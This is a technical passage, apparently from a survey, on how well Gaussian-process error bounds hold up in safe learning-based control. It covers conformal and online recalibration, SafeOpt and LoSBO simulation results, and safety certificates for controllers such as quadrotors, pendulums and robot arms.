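| 100 | 3.39 | 0.14% |

When the standard deviation is estimated from ten measurements, a 99.9% interval that uses the Gaussian multiplier fails about nine times as often as it should. Student's t multiplier corrects for this, but it assumes that the errors are Gaussian. As the earlier examples showed, bounds can pass a check at 95% and still fail at 99.9% when the errors are heavy-tailed. The correction also leaves out the uncertainty from fitting kernel parameters to few data.

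The theorems for a fixed function require an upper limit on the noise scale R. For ten measurements with Gaussian errors and sample standard deviation s, the chi-squared distribution gives a limit of 1.6s at 95% confidence and 2.8s at 99.9%. Using this limit instead of s widens the noise part of the bound by the same factor.

### A simulated three-tank process

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* reports held-out coverage for a system of three water tanks, which is more realistic than its polynomial example. The tanks drain through controllable valves and exchange water through openings between neighbours. A Gaussian process learns what a linear model of the water levels leaves out. The table shows how many test points fell inside nominal 95% intervals for five of the eight kernels.

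| Kernel | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Linear plus squared-exponential | 95.1% | 86.9% | 64.4% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

With the squared-exponential kernel, the bounds appear safe in two tanks but fail almost half the time in the third. Checking only Tank 1 would not have revealed this problem.

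The study also compares the full model with sparse models, which save computation by summarizing the data with a small number of artificial inputs. The full model covered every test point in all three tanks. A sparse model with 10 artificial inputs covered 82.0% on average, with 80.5%, 72.5% and 93.0% in the individual tanks. With 20 inputs, the average was 94.5%, very close to the nominal level, but coverage was 100% in two tanks and only 83.5% in Tank 2. The full model's 100% coverage is not a sign of good calibration. In Tank 1, the full model and the sparse model with 20 inputs both covered every point, although the full model's typical prediction error was almost twice as large.

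All these data come from a simulator that computes the flows from a standard formula for water leaving through an opening, and adds sensor noise and a slowly drifting pump disturbance in Tank 2. The initial model used 200 samples, taken once per second near a steady operating point. The water levels took one to two minutes to settle after a change, so 200 seconds contain only a few independent stretches of behaviour.

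The paper does not describe how the test points were generated, how many there were, or whether they contained sensor noise. The reported coverage of 99.9% requires at least 667 test points in the kernel comparison. In the sparse comparison, every figure for a single tank is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 test points. There were also 200 training samples, and the paper does not rule out overlap between the two sets. The figures show that coverage can vary widely with the kernel and the tank, but they do not give a reliable failure rate for a new run of the process.

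In the closed-loop simulations, the safe controller kept the levels within their limits in all five iterations. Even if these were five independent tests, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### Recalibrating the multiplier

If intervals are too narrow on held-out data, the three-tank study proposes multiplying σ by a single factor of at least 1, chosen so that the rescaled μ ± 1.96σ contains 95% of a validation set. For the squared-exponential kernel in Tank 2, this factor would be about 2.6 if the errors were Gaussian. The paper claims that the rescaling preserves the theoretical guarantee, which is true if the guarantee held beforehand, because a larger σ only widens the band. If the kernel or the norm bound was wrong, 95% coverage on the validation set does not show whether the bound holds at a much smaller failure probability δ.

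In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) set the multiplier directly from the held-out data and also change the shape of the band.

1. Split the data into a training part and a calibration part with N points. Fit μ to the training part.
2. For each calibration point, compute the z-score (y − μ(x))/σ(x).
3. Sort the z-scores. For an upper limit that should hold with probability p, use the p(N + 1)-th smallest as the multiplier. With N = 199 and p = 0.95, this is the 190th.
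4. Search for new kernel parameters that enter σ but not μ. Recompute the multiplier for each candidate and keep the parameters that give the narrowest intervals on the calibration points.

Because of step 4, the method effectively trains two Gaussian processes, one for predictions and one for widths. On seven benchmark data sets, its 95% intervals were 33% to 55% as wide as those from rescaling the original σ. Recalibration can narrow a band as well as widen it. On the Boston house prices, the average width was 7.4 for the uncorrected model, 1.4 after rescaling and 0.76 with the new parameters.

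By the accompanying theorem, coverage for a new measurement, averaged over inputs, is within 1/(N + 1) of p. But the usual proof of such a result requires σ to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration data. Step 4 chooses the parameters whose intervals are narrowest on those same data, which favours parameters for which the calibration errors happened to be small. Choosing the parameters on one part of the data and the multiplier on another avoids this problem.

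The experiments show no loss of calibration from this choice, but they could not have revealed a small one. With about 100 Boston houses for calibration and 100 for testing, sampling error alone produces a typical gap of 5.6 percentage points between the intended and the observed coverage. The published scores correspond to gaps of about 5.5 points for the new method and for simple rescaling, and 20 points for the uncorrected model. (The printed formula adds the squared gaps over 21 levels, but the values make sense only as averages.)

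### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the multiplier from held-out data and guarantees coverage without requiring a correct kernel or Gaussian noise. Its central assumption is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration points and the new point is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

1. Fit μ and σ to the training data and leave them unchanged.
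2. Give each of the n calibration points the score |y − μ(x)|/σ(x).
3. Let k be (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new input x, predict that y lies in μ(x) ± qσ(x).

Under exchangeability, the new point's score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least 1 − δ. A poor model produces large scores and a wide interval, but the coverage still holds. In simulations, *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) found that the error rate of Gaussian process intervals depended on the assumed kernel parameter, while the error rate of conformal intervals stayed near the stated level.

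If k exceeds n, no calibration score is large enough, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration points for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001. With δ = 0.001 and exactly 999 points, q is the largest score, so a single outlier determines the width of every interval.

The stated probability also averages over calibration sets. With 999 points and δ = 0.001, the actual failure rate exceeds 0.001 in 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 0.003 in 5% of them. An engineer who uses the largest score needs 2,995 points to be 95% confident that the rate for their particular calibration set is at most 0.001. Showing the same failure rate with the same confidence by testing alone takes 2,995 tests without a failure. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler inequality for this kind of guarantee, which requires about 1.5 million trajectories at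 these levels.

Holding out calibration points leaves fewer for fitting the model. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (Papadopoulos, 2023) avoids the split by using full conformal prediction. The method adds a candidate value for the new measurement to the data, refits the model and scores every point the same way. It keeps the candidate unless its score is among the most extreme. All points must be treated alike because a model's errors are usually smaller on its own training data than on new data. The calculation is feasible for Gaussian processes because μ is linear in the measurements, so the ranking of the scores can change at only finitely many candidate values. The ranks still move in steps of 1/(n + 1), so δ = 0.001 needs 999 data points here too.

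*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) uses a method between the two versions. It rotates the held-out part through the data, as in cross-validation, and scales the scores by σ. Papadopoulos points out that jackknife+, a related method based on leave-one-out errors, guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2δ.

All these guarantees are for y, but they also give a bound on f if the new measurement's error is independent of the data and equally likely to be positive or negative at every input. When f(x) lies above the interval, y is also above it at least half the time, and the same holds below. Since the interval misses y with probability at most δ, it misses f(x) with probability at most 2δ. The drawback is that an interval for y can never be much narrower than the noise, even when the model estimates f very precisely.

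### Average coverage and coverage at each input

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. With δ = 0.05, the intervals can fail at every input in a region that holds 5% of the data and still meet the guarantee. Cautious operators avoid states near a safety limit, so these states are often rare in calibration data, and the failures can be concentrated there, where the certificate matters.

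Dividing the error by σ helps if σ is larger where the model is worse, which is why Papadopoulos uses such scores. If σ is small in a region where the model is wrong, the common multiplier q may still be too small there.

Calibrating each region separately gives each one its own coverage guarantee, but 20 regions at δ = 0.001 need 19,980 calibration points in total. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average within each region.

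### When the controller changes the data

A calibrated controller acts differently from the one that collected the calibration data, so it visits different states, and the errors there are not exchangeable with the calibration errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this shift reverses the effect of the safety margin.

A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, where u is the control input. The real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3, x rises, and every run is safe. In 90% of runs the largest model error is at most 1.34, and the engineer uses this as the margin. The new controller must keep the predicted rate at or above 1.34 − 0.5x, so it applies a u of at least 0.84. This drives x down, and in every run the model error exceeds 1.34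 and x falls below 0 within 0.64 time units, even when it starts at 1.

A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but no statistical treatment of the calibration data could have revealed the mistake, because the data contained only one control input.

The same problem arises when other agents react to the machine. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), the calibrated controller keeps a larger distance from other agents, and their response changes the prediction errors.

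One remedy is to recalibrate in episodes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues run the current controller with margin r, collect new trajectories and compute the conformal limit q on their errors. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the largest model error can grow when the margin changes by one unit. If r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.2, the next margin is 1.25. With κ = 0.9 it is 3. The constant κ depends on slope limits for the unknown system, and the general formula for it grows exponentially with the length of the run. The guarantee is therefore no longer free of assumptions about f. It needs the same kind of knowledge as the earlier theorems, and the convergence proof requires κ below 1/3.

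*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) also uses a slope limit, but applies it within small regions of the input space. The smaller the region, the less the errors can differ between calibration and use.

Another remedy is to weight the calibration points by how much more often the new controller produces such data than the old one did. The weighting reduces the effective sample size. If the new input has a weight of 10 and the calibration points have an average weight of 1, a finite interval at δ = 0.001 needs 9,990 calibration points instead of 999. Weighting cannot help with states that the old controller never visited. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the weights are hard to compute in high-dimensional problems, which has limited practical use.

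*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines a conformal limit on the prediction error with a second limit that defines the region containing most of the calibration data. A controller that stays inside this region avoids unfamiliar states, but it may still visit the region's difficult parts more often than they appear in the calibration data.

### Adjusting the multiplier during operation

Online conformal methods do not assume exchangeability and adjust the multiplier after each observed success or failure. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2024) does this for predictions, with coverage that holds as a long-run average. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies the idea to safe search. Its algorithm needs only a tolerated share of unsafe trials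 and at least one input known to be safe, not a norm bound.

Take a run of 1,000 trials with a tolerated share of 1%, an update rate of 1 and a counter that starts at 0.

1. After an unsafe trial, the counter rises by 0.992. After a safe one, it falls by 0.008.
2. The multiplier is the two-sided Gaussian value whose coverage equals the counter. A counter of 0.95 gives 1.96, and a counter of 0 or less gives 0.
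3. If the counter reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite, and the algorithm may try only the inputs known to be safe.

Since these inputs cannot cause a violation, the counter cannot rise far above 1, and the run contains at most 10 unsafe trials whatever the unknown function is. However, the multiplier rises only after failures. It jumps to 2.65 after the first unsafe trial and returns to 0 after 124 safe ones. At 0, the algorithm accepts any input whose predicted value is safe, with no margin. A higher starting value for the counter makes the first trials more cautious.

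The count also works only if the algorithm observes every violation correctly. For noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues provide a second version, which needs a known limit on the tail of the noise and holds with a chosen probability. As with held-out tests, noisy measurements require an assumption that the noiseless version avoids.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to cases where nobody can observe whether a violation occurred. In a clinical trial, for example, a new treatment may have to do at least as well as the standard one, within some tolerance, but no patient receives both. The paper uses split conformal prediction to compute an upper limit on the outcome under the standard treatment, then compares the new treatment with that limit. Because the limit can be wrong, the search has to target a lower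 violation rate than the user tolerates. If the patients differ from those in the calibration data, the method reweights that data.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) develops an online method for controllers that plan several steps ahead, with coverage over the whole prediction horizon. It notes that earlier online methods guaranteed coverage for only one step or one instant.

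A long-run average is suitable when a few poor outcomes are acceptable. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that adaptive methods generally don't give the probability that a particular run is safe. For example, if the user of the search algorithm tolerates one violation in 1,000 trials and starts the counter at 0, that violation can happen on the first trial, when the multiplier is still 0.

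## Controllers: what happens to a safety certificate when the bound fails

A safety certificate for a learned controller guarantees that if the error bound holds everywhere the controller takes the machine, the machine satisfies its constraint. With a uniform bound, the probability of a violation is therefore at most δ over the whole run, however long.

The certificate also depends on every assumption behind the bound. Suppose an engineer chooses δ = 0.1% and believes there is a 5% chance that the norm bound B is too small. The probability of a violation can then be as high as 5.1%. Reducing δ to 0.01% lowers this figure only to 5.0% and makes the band wider.

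A band can fail without the machine violating its safety constraint. A controller that must keep a quantity above a limit uses only the band's lower edge, and only at the states it visits. The machine is unaffected if f leaves the band at other states or through the upper edge. Even where f falls below the band, it may still be above the limit. The share of data sets on which a band fails can therefore be much larger than the share of runs in which a machine violates its constraint.

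### Too narrow and too wide

If the band is too narrow, the controller accepts unsafe actions without warning, because σ does not respond to unexpected measurements nearby. The mistake becomes visible only in the next measurement. A controller can compare each new measurement with the band, allowing for noise, and switch to a backup when it falls outside, but this is too late if the first miss is a collision.

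If the band is too wide, no action passes the check. An algorithm that tunes a controller between experiments can then keep the current setting and lose only some performance. But a quadrotor in flight has to act at every moment, so a very wide band can be as dangerous as a narrow one unless there is a backup controller whose safety does not depend on the same bound.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, tunes a machine by trying only settings that are safe according to an error bound. The machine's performance with setting x is f(x), and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The user supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply f can change. Fiedler and colleagues describe the four steps that SafeOpt repeats.

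1. Fit a Gaussian process to all measurements so far and compute the limits μ ± βσ for every setting on a grid. Keep the tightest limits from all rounds.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x that is already safe has a lower limit of at least h + L|x − x′|.
3. Select the safe settings that could still be the best, and those that could enlarge the safe set if f were as high there as the upper limit allows.
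4. Among the selected settings, measure the one with the widest band.

The safe set never shrinks, so if the bound fails in one round, unsafe settings can remain available for the rest of the run. The bound therefore has to hold for all sample sizes simultaneously.

Existing implementations replace the multiplier from theory with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list a multiplier of 2 in quadrotor experiments and in a study of safe exploration, 3 in a robot-tracking method and in the safe-learning algorithm GoSafe, and 4 in a later, more scalable algorithm related to GoSafe. In the log-determinant formula, the multiplier β is always larger than the norm bound B, so the formula can justify a constant of 2, 3 or 4 only for functions whose norm is smaller than that constant.

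### Unsafe trials in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 measurements per run. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average, which made a substantial part of the domain unsafe. The algorithm received a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope of the true function. The table compares SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt with a multiplier computed from theory for three values of B and δ = 0.01, and their own algorithm LoSBO, which does not need a norm bound. Final performance is how far the function's value at the recommended setting lies above the threshold, as a share of the greatest possible distance above it.

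| Algorithm | Runs not started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. The paper's text presents this function as an example, but its table shows it was the worst of the 100. The average across the functions was 3.95%, and since none had a higher rate than the worst one, at least 14 must have had violations. That average is much lower than the 27% of bands that failed in the paper's simulation without a controller. A search checks only the lower edge of the band, near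 settings it already considers safe.

On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe when the assumed norm B was 2.5 instead of the correct 10, although the theorem's nominal limit was 100. With B = 10, a million runs produced no violations, but nearly a third never started. An engineer who doubles B to be cautious loses more than two thirds of the runs.

The margin at the starting point explains these numbers. For the comparison, the paper describes noise that never exceeds 0.01 and a model with λ = 0.01. With a kernel of amplitude 1, σ at the measured setting is 0.10 after one measurement. The lower limit is then below the prediction by 0.20 with a multiplier of 2, and by 0.29 with B = 2.5, 1.03 with B = 10 and 2.03 with B = 20. If the starting point is less than one unit above the threshold, SafeOpt with the correct norm cannot add any new settings.

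Most of this margin of 1.03 comes from a loose formula, which multiplies B by the full σ even at a setting the algorithm has just measured. The tighter bound described earlier multiplies B only by the limited-data part and gives a margin of 0.14. It is valid under the same assumptions and is narrower here than the band with a multiplier of 2. Fiedler and colleagues did not test it, so their comparison overstates how much a valid bound must reduce exploration.

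A correct norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. The same paper ran SafeOpt with Matérn kernels whose length scale was four times too long, while assuming a norm of 10. By the scaling rule given earlier, the norm under the longer length scale can be up to eight times as large, so B could be far too small. Many runs became unsafe, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 12.57% unsafe runs overall and 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, yet the average over functions cannot exceed the worst one.

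### Successful flights with the same kind of algorithm

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to constraints that are separate from performance. A controller with high gains may track a path well on average but overshoot and exceed its input limits, and a threshold on average performance would not rule it out. Their algorithm models performance and each constraint, measures all of them in every experiment, and tries only settings that should satisfy every constraint with high probability. They report that it tuned linear and nonlinear controllers on a real quadrotor quickly and safely, and that it used what it learned at one flying speed to adapt the controller to others.

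These results are compatible with the simulated failures, because a few successful runs are weak evidence about rare violations. At the average violation rate of 3.95%, ten runs on ten different functions would have a 67% chance of all staying safe. Even on the worst function, a single run stays safe 71% of the time.

The quadrotor's performance may also vary more smoothly than the simulated functions, which had norm 10 under a kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. Nobody knows the norm of a quadrotor's performance function, but if it is below 2 under the chosen kernel, a multiplier of 2 may be nearly enough. The simulation also counts every value below the threshold as a violation, however small the shortfall. On a real vehicle, measurement noise can hide a small shortfall, and flying slightly worse than required does not necessarily cause a crash.

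Engineers can also use experience from earlier flights to choose the kernel and multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues argue that tuning the multiplier by trial and error results in a different algorithm, since the trials may be unsafe. They conclude that SafeOpt's practical successes show that it behaves cautiously, but not that it enforces hard safety constraints. Caution may be enough for a robot that can fall without damage, but it is not enough for a medical device, where a violation harms a patient.

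### A slope limit instead of a norm bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising settings but does not use it to decide which settings are safe. Fiedler and colleagues assume that the slope of f never exceeds L and that no measurement error exceeds a known limit. After a measurement y at x, the algorithm adds a setting x′ to the safe set if

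y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is at least the noise limit. The proof takes one line: f(x) is at least y − E, and between x and x′ the function can fall by at most L|x − x′|. For h = 0, y = 0.50, E = 0.02 and L = 4, all settings within 0.12 of x are safe.

This guarantee has no failure probability, and it holds for any kernel and any multiplier β. A poor model only makes the search less efficient. Users can therefore tune β freely, even during a run. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2.

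In their tests, they set E to twice the noise limit to avoid false alarms. If E equals the noise limit, the algorithm may try a setting exactly at the threshold, where a negative error produces a measurement below h. An operator could mistake this for a real violation and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E keeps the measurements above h as well.

LoSBO performed best in the comparison, but the proof guaranteed its zero violations because the algorithm received a correct slope limit L, computed from the true function. The experiment therefore tests how well LoSBO explores, not how safe it is when L is wrong. If the true slope in the example above could reach 8 instead of 4, f could fall almost 0.5 below the threshold at a distance of 0.12.

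The low noise also favoured LoSBO. Its margin at a measured setting was only 0.02, but it would be 2 with errors of up to 1. LoSBO checks safety using one measurement at a time, so unlike a Gaussian process, it does not average out noise.

LoSBO is also vulnerable to heavy-tailed noise, which can exceed any finite limit E. Suppose the errors follow the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom used earlier and the user sets E to four standard deviations. In about 6% of runs with 20 measurements, at least one measurement is too high by more than E, compared with 0.06% for Gaussian errors. Such an error does not always lead to a violation, but any unsafe settings it adds to the safe set stay there.

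SafeOpt has a proof that, under suitable conditions, it eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. The proof does not carry over to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they did not encounter any such functions. For problems with more settings to tune, they propose a variant that searches within the safe balls around the measurements and needs no grid. On one-dimensional test functions, the variant did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid multiplier. They also ran it on benchmark functions with 2, 6 and 10 inputs.

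### Is a slope limit easier to know?

Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the slope limit L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and leave each case to the engineer's judgment. L bounds how sensitive performance is to a setting, which many engineers can estimate, but there is no comparable rule for a norm. Tokmak and colleagues object that both L and the noise limit are unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

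A norm bound implies a slope limit, so a slope limit is never harder to know than a norm bound. For a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and length scale ℓ, a function of norm at most B has a slope of at most B/ℓ. With B = 10 and ℓ = 0.14, the limit is about 71. The converse is false, since a function with a kink can have a small slope and an infinite norm.

Even so, finding a useful L is hard for a controller close to instability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by the setting a at each step. It is stable for a = 0.9999 and unstable for a = 1.0001. If the system starts at a distance of 1 from its target, the distance after 1,000 steps is a¹⁰⁰⁰. The slope of this distance with respect to a is 0.04 at a = 0.99, 1,000 at a = 1 and about 21 million at a = 1.01.

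If the search range extends to 1.01, a slope limit for the whole range is 21 million. Suppose the final distance must not exceed 1 and the current setting is a = 0.999, where the distance is 0.37. The algorithm may then change a by only 0.00000003 per step, although any increase up to 0.001 would be safe.

The slope limit L has to hold only where f is safe. If f is continuous and all settings between two points are available, a straight path from a safe setting to an unsafe one must cross the threshold. All settings before the first crossing are safe, so their slopes determine how soon the path can reach the threshold. In the example, only settings up to a = 1 are safe, so L = 1,000 is enough, and the permitted change grows to 0.0006. The engineer still has to know how steep performance can become just before it reaches the threshold, which is often the least familiar part of the machine's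 behaviour.

### An estimated norm on a real pendulum

Tokmak and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep the norm bound but estimate it from data. They do not need a separate Lipschitz constant because a norm bound also limits how much f can differ between two settings:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

An estimate of B that is too low therefore both narrows the band and lets the algorithm move too far from a safe setting.

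In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when it assumed a norm of B = 1, and did not find the maximum within the available rounds when it assumed B = 25. The method with an estimated norm found the maximum and stayed safe. The results were similar in six simulated control tasks, where the goal was to correct a trained controller after its environment changed, such as when wind was added for a lunar lander. With a small norm, SafeOpt often violated the safety limit, sometimes crashing the lander. With a large norm, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. In the tasks with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt made no noticeable progress even with the small norm, because its grid was too coarse. The norms for SafeOpt were guesses, so the comparison shows how bad guesses affect it but does not show how it would perform with a norm chosen by a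 well-informed engineer.

The hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps upright. The algorithm tuned two parameters of the balancing controller in 30 experiments, all of them safe, and improved the controller significantly. However, the 30 experiments were all part of one search, and each used settings close to ones that had already worked. With the paper's default parameters, the method's nominal probability of keeping an entire search safe is 89%. One safe search is the expected result at that level, but a method with only a 75% chance of keeping a search safe would probably have produced one too.

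The printed formulas are also inconsistent about the noise. With the paper's noise scale of 0.01, the posterior uses λ = 0.0001, while the multiplier uses λ = 0.01. After one measurement, the noise term in the multiplier is 0.37, instead of the 4.3 that the posterior's λ would give. If the code uses the printed formulas, the theorem does not cover the resulting band. This probably matters little in practice when the estimated norm is large, because Bσ is then far larger than the likely error at measured settings. With B = 5, the band there extends about five noise standard deviations to each side.

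### Certificates computed from theoretical bounds

Some controllers do use multipliers from a theorem. In a 2021 simulation, Fiedler and colleagues used 100 samples and δ = 0.001 to compute the error band for a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and tightens the constraint at each step to allow for model error. Errors at early steps shift the later states, so the tightening tends to grow along the plan, and a wide band can make the whole plan infeasible even if the first step is easy. The example shows that a band from theory can be narrow enough for planning. For λ below 1, however, the band is valid only if the code did not use the paper's misprinted multiplier.

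In 2019, Lederer and colleagues certified a simulated robot arm with two joints. Their certificate limits how far the arm can stray from a planned path once the initial error has died down. The limit equals the bound on the model error divided by a constant that grows with the controller's gains, so the certificate weakens gradually when the bound fails. If the real model error is twice the computed bound everywhere, the arm can stray twice as far as the certified limit. Near an obstacle, however, even a small excess may cause a collision. The stated probability is also an average over the prior, so it does not directly apply to this particular arm.

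Reed and colleagues use barrier certificates for systems with random disturbances. A barrier function assigns every state a nonnegative value, at most η at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. If its expected value rises by at most c per step for every function inside the error band, the probability of reaching the unsafe region within N steps is at most η + cN. With η = 0.01, c = 0.0005 and N = 100, this bound is 6%. It covers only the disturbances, so we must add the probability δ that the error band fails. With δ = 5%, the certificate guarantees safety with probability at least 89%.

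The addition also requires a band that holds at all states at once. Only the deterministic one of Reed and colleagues' bounds does, and it raises c because it is wider.

### Feasibility under chi-squared noise

The controller example from the first section comes from a benchmark that Teutsch and colleagues used to compare error bounds. The next state, 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), must be at least 0.05x. With the largest permitted action, u = 2.05, the controller can tolerate a half-width of at most

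1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x).

If μ(x) is close to zero, this is about 0.15 at x = −2 and 1.95 at x = 2, so a widening band removes the permitted actions on the left first.

With δ = 0.001, Teutsch and colleagues measured the share of 1,000 states between −2 and 2 that had at least one permitted action as the number of measurements grew to 1,000. They call this share the "success rate". With sub-Gaussian noise, the log-determinant formula gave the lowest rate. The bound whose multiplier grows like √n gave a slightly higher rate than their own bound when there were few measurements, by less than 1.1%, but soon gave a lower one. With their bound, the cost of the chosen actions was also close to the cost with a perfectly known f.

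They then repeated the test with chi-squared noise.

| Bound | States with a permitted action |
|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | above zero throughout, 71.6% at the end |
| Truncated readings with the grid argument | zero after more than 50 measurements |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan's truncation bound | zero throughout |
| Variance only | zero throughout |

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the zero for the variance-only bound comes from its multiplier. Because the bound has to hold at all 1,000 grid points and for every sample size, the multiplier is already about 1,280 after one measurement. The noise term can then reach 18 at the measured state, although f never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The pointwise version of the bound has a noise term of at most 0.45, but its guarantee is weaker.

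The controller could have found a permitted action in more states by ignoring the data. The benchmark assumes B = 1, which implies |f(x)| ≤ 1. With a prediction of zero and a half-width of 1, every state above −0.11 has a permitted action, and these states make up 53% of the test states. Intersecting the variance-only band with this limit would have raised the share of test states with a permitted action from zero to at least 53%.

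The success rate measures feasibility, as the share of states at which the controller finds an action that passes its own check. It does not measure whether the real next state satisfies the constraint. A band that is too narrow raises the rate, and an accurate prediction with no margin would score close to 100%. Measuring safety would require applying each chosen action to the true system and counting the violations over many data sets. Such a test would be especially useful here because the assumed norm is too small, so the theorem does not guarantee that the actions found at 71.6% of the states are safe.
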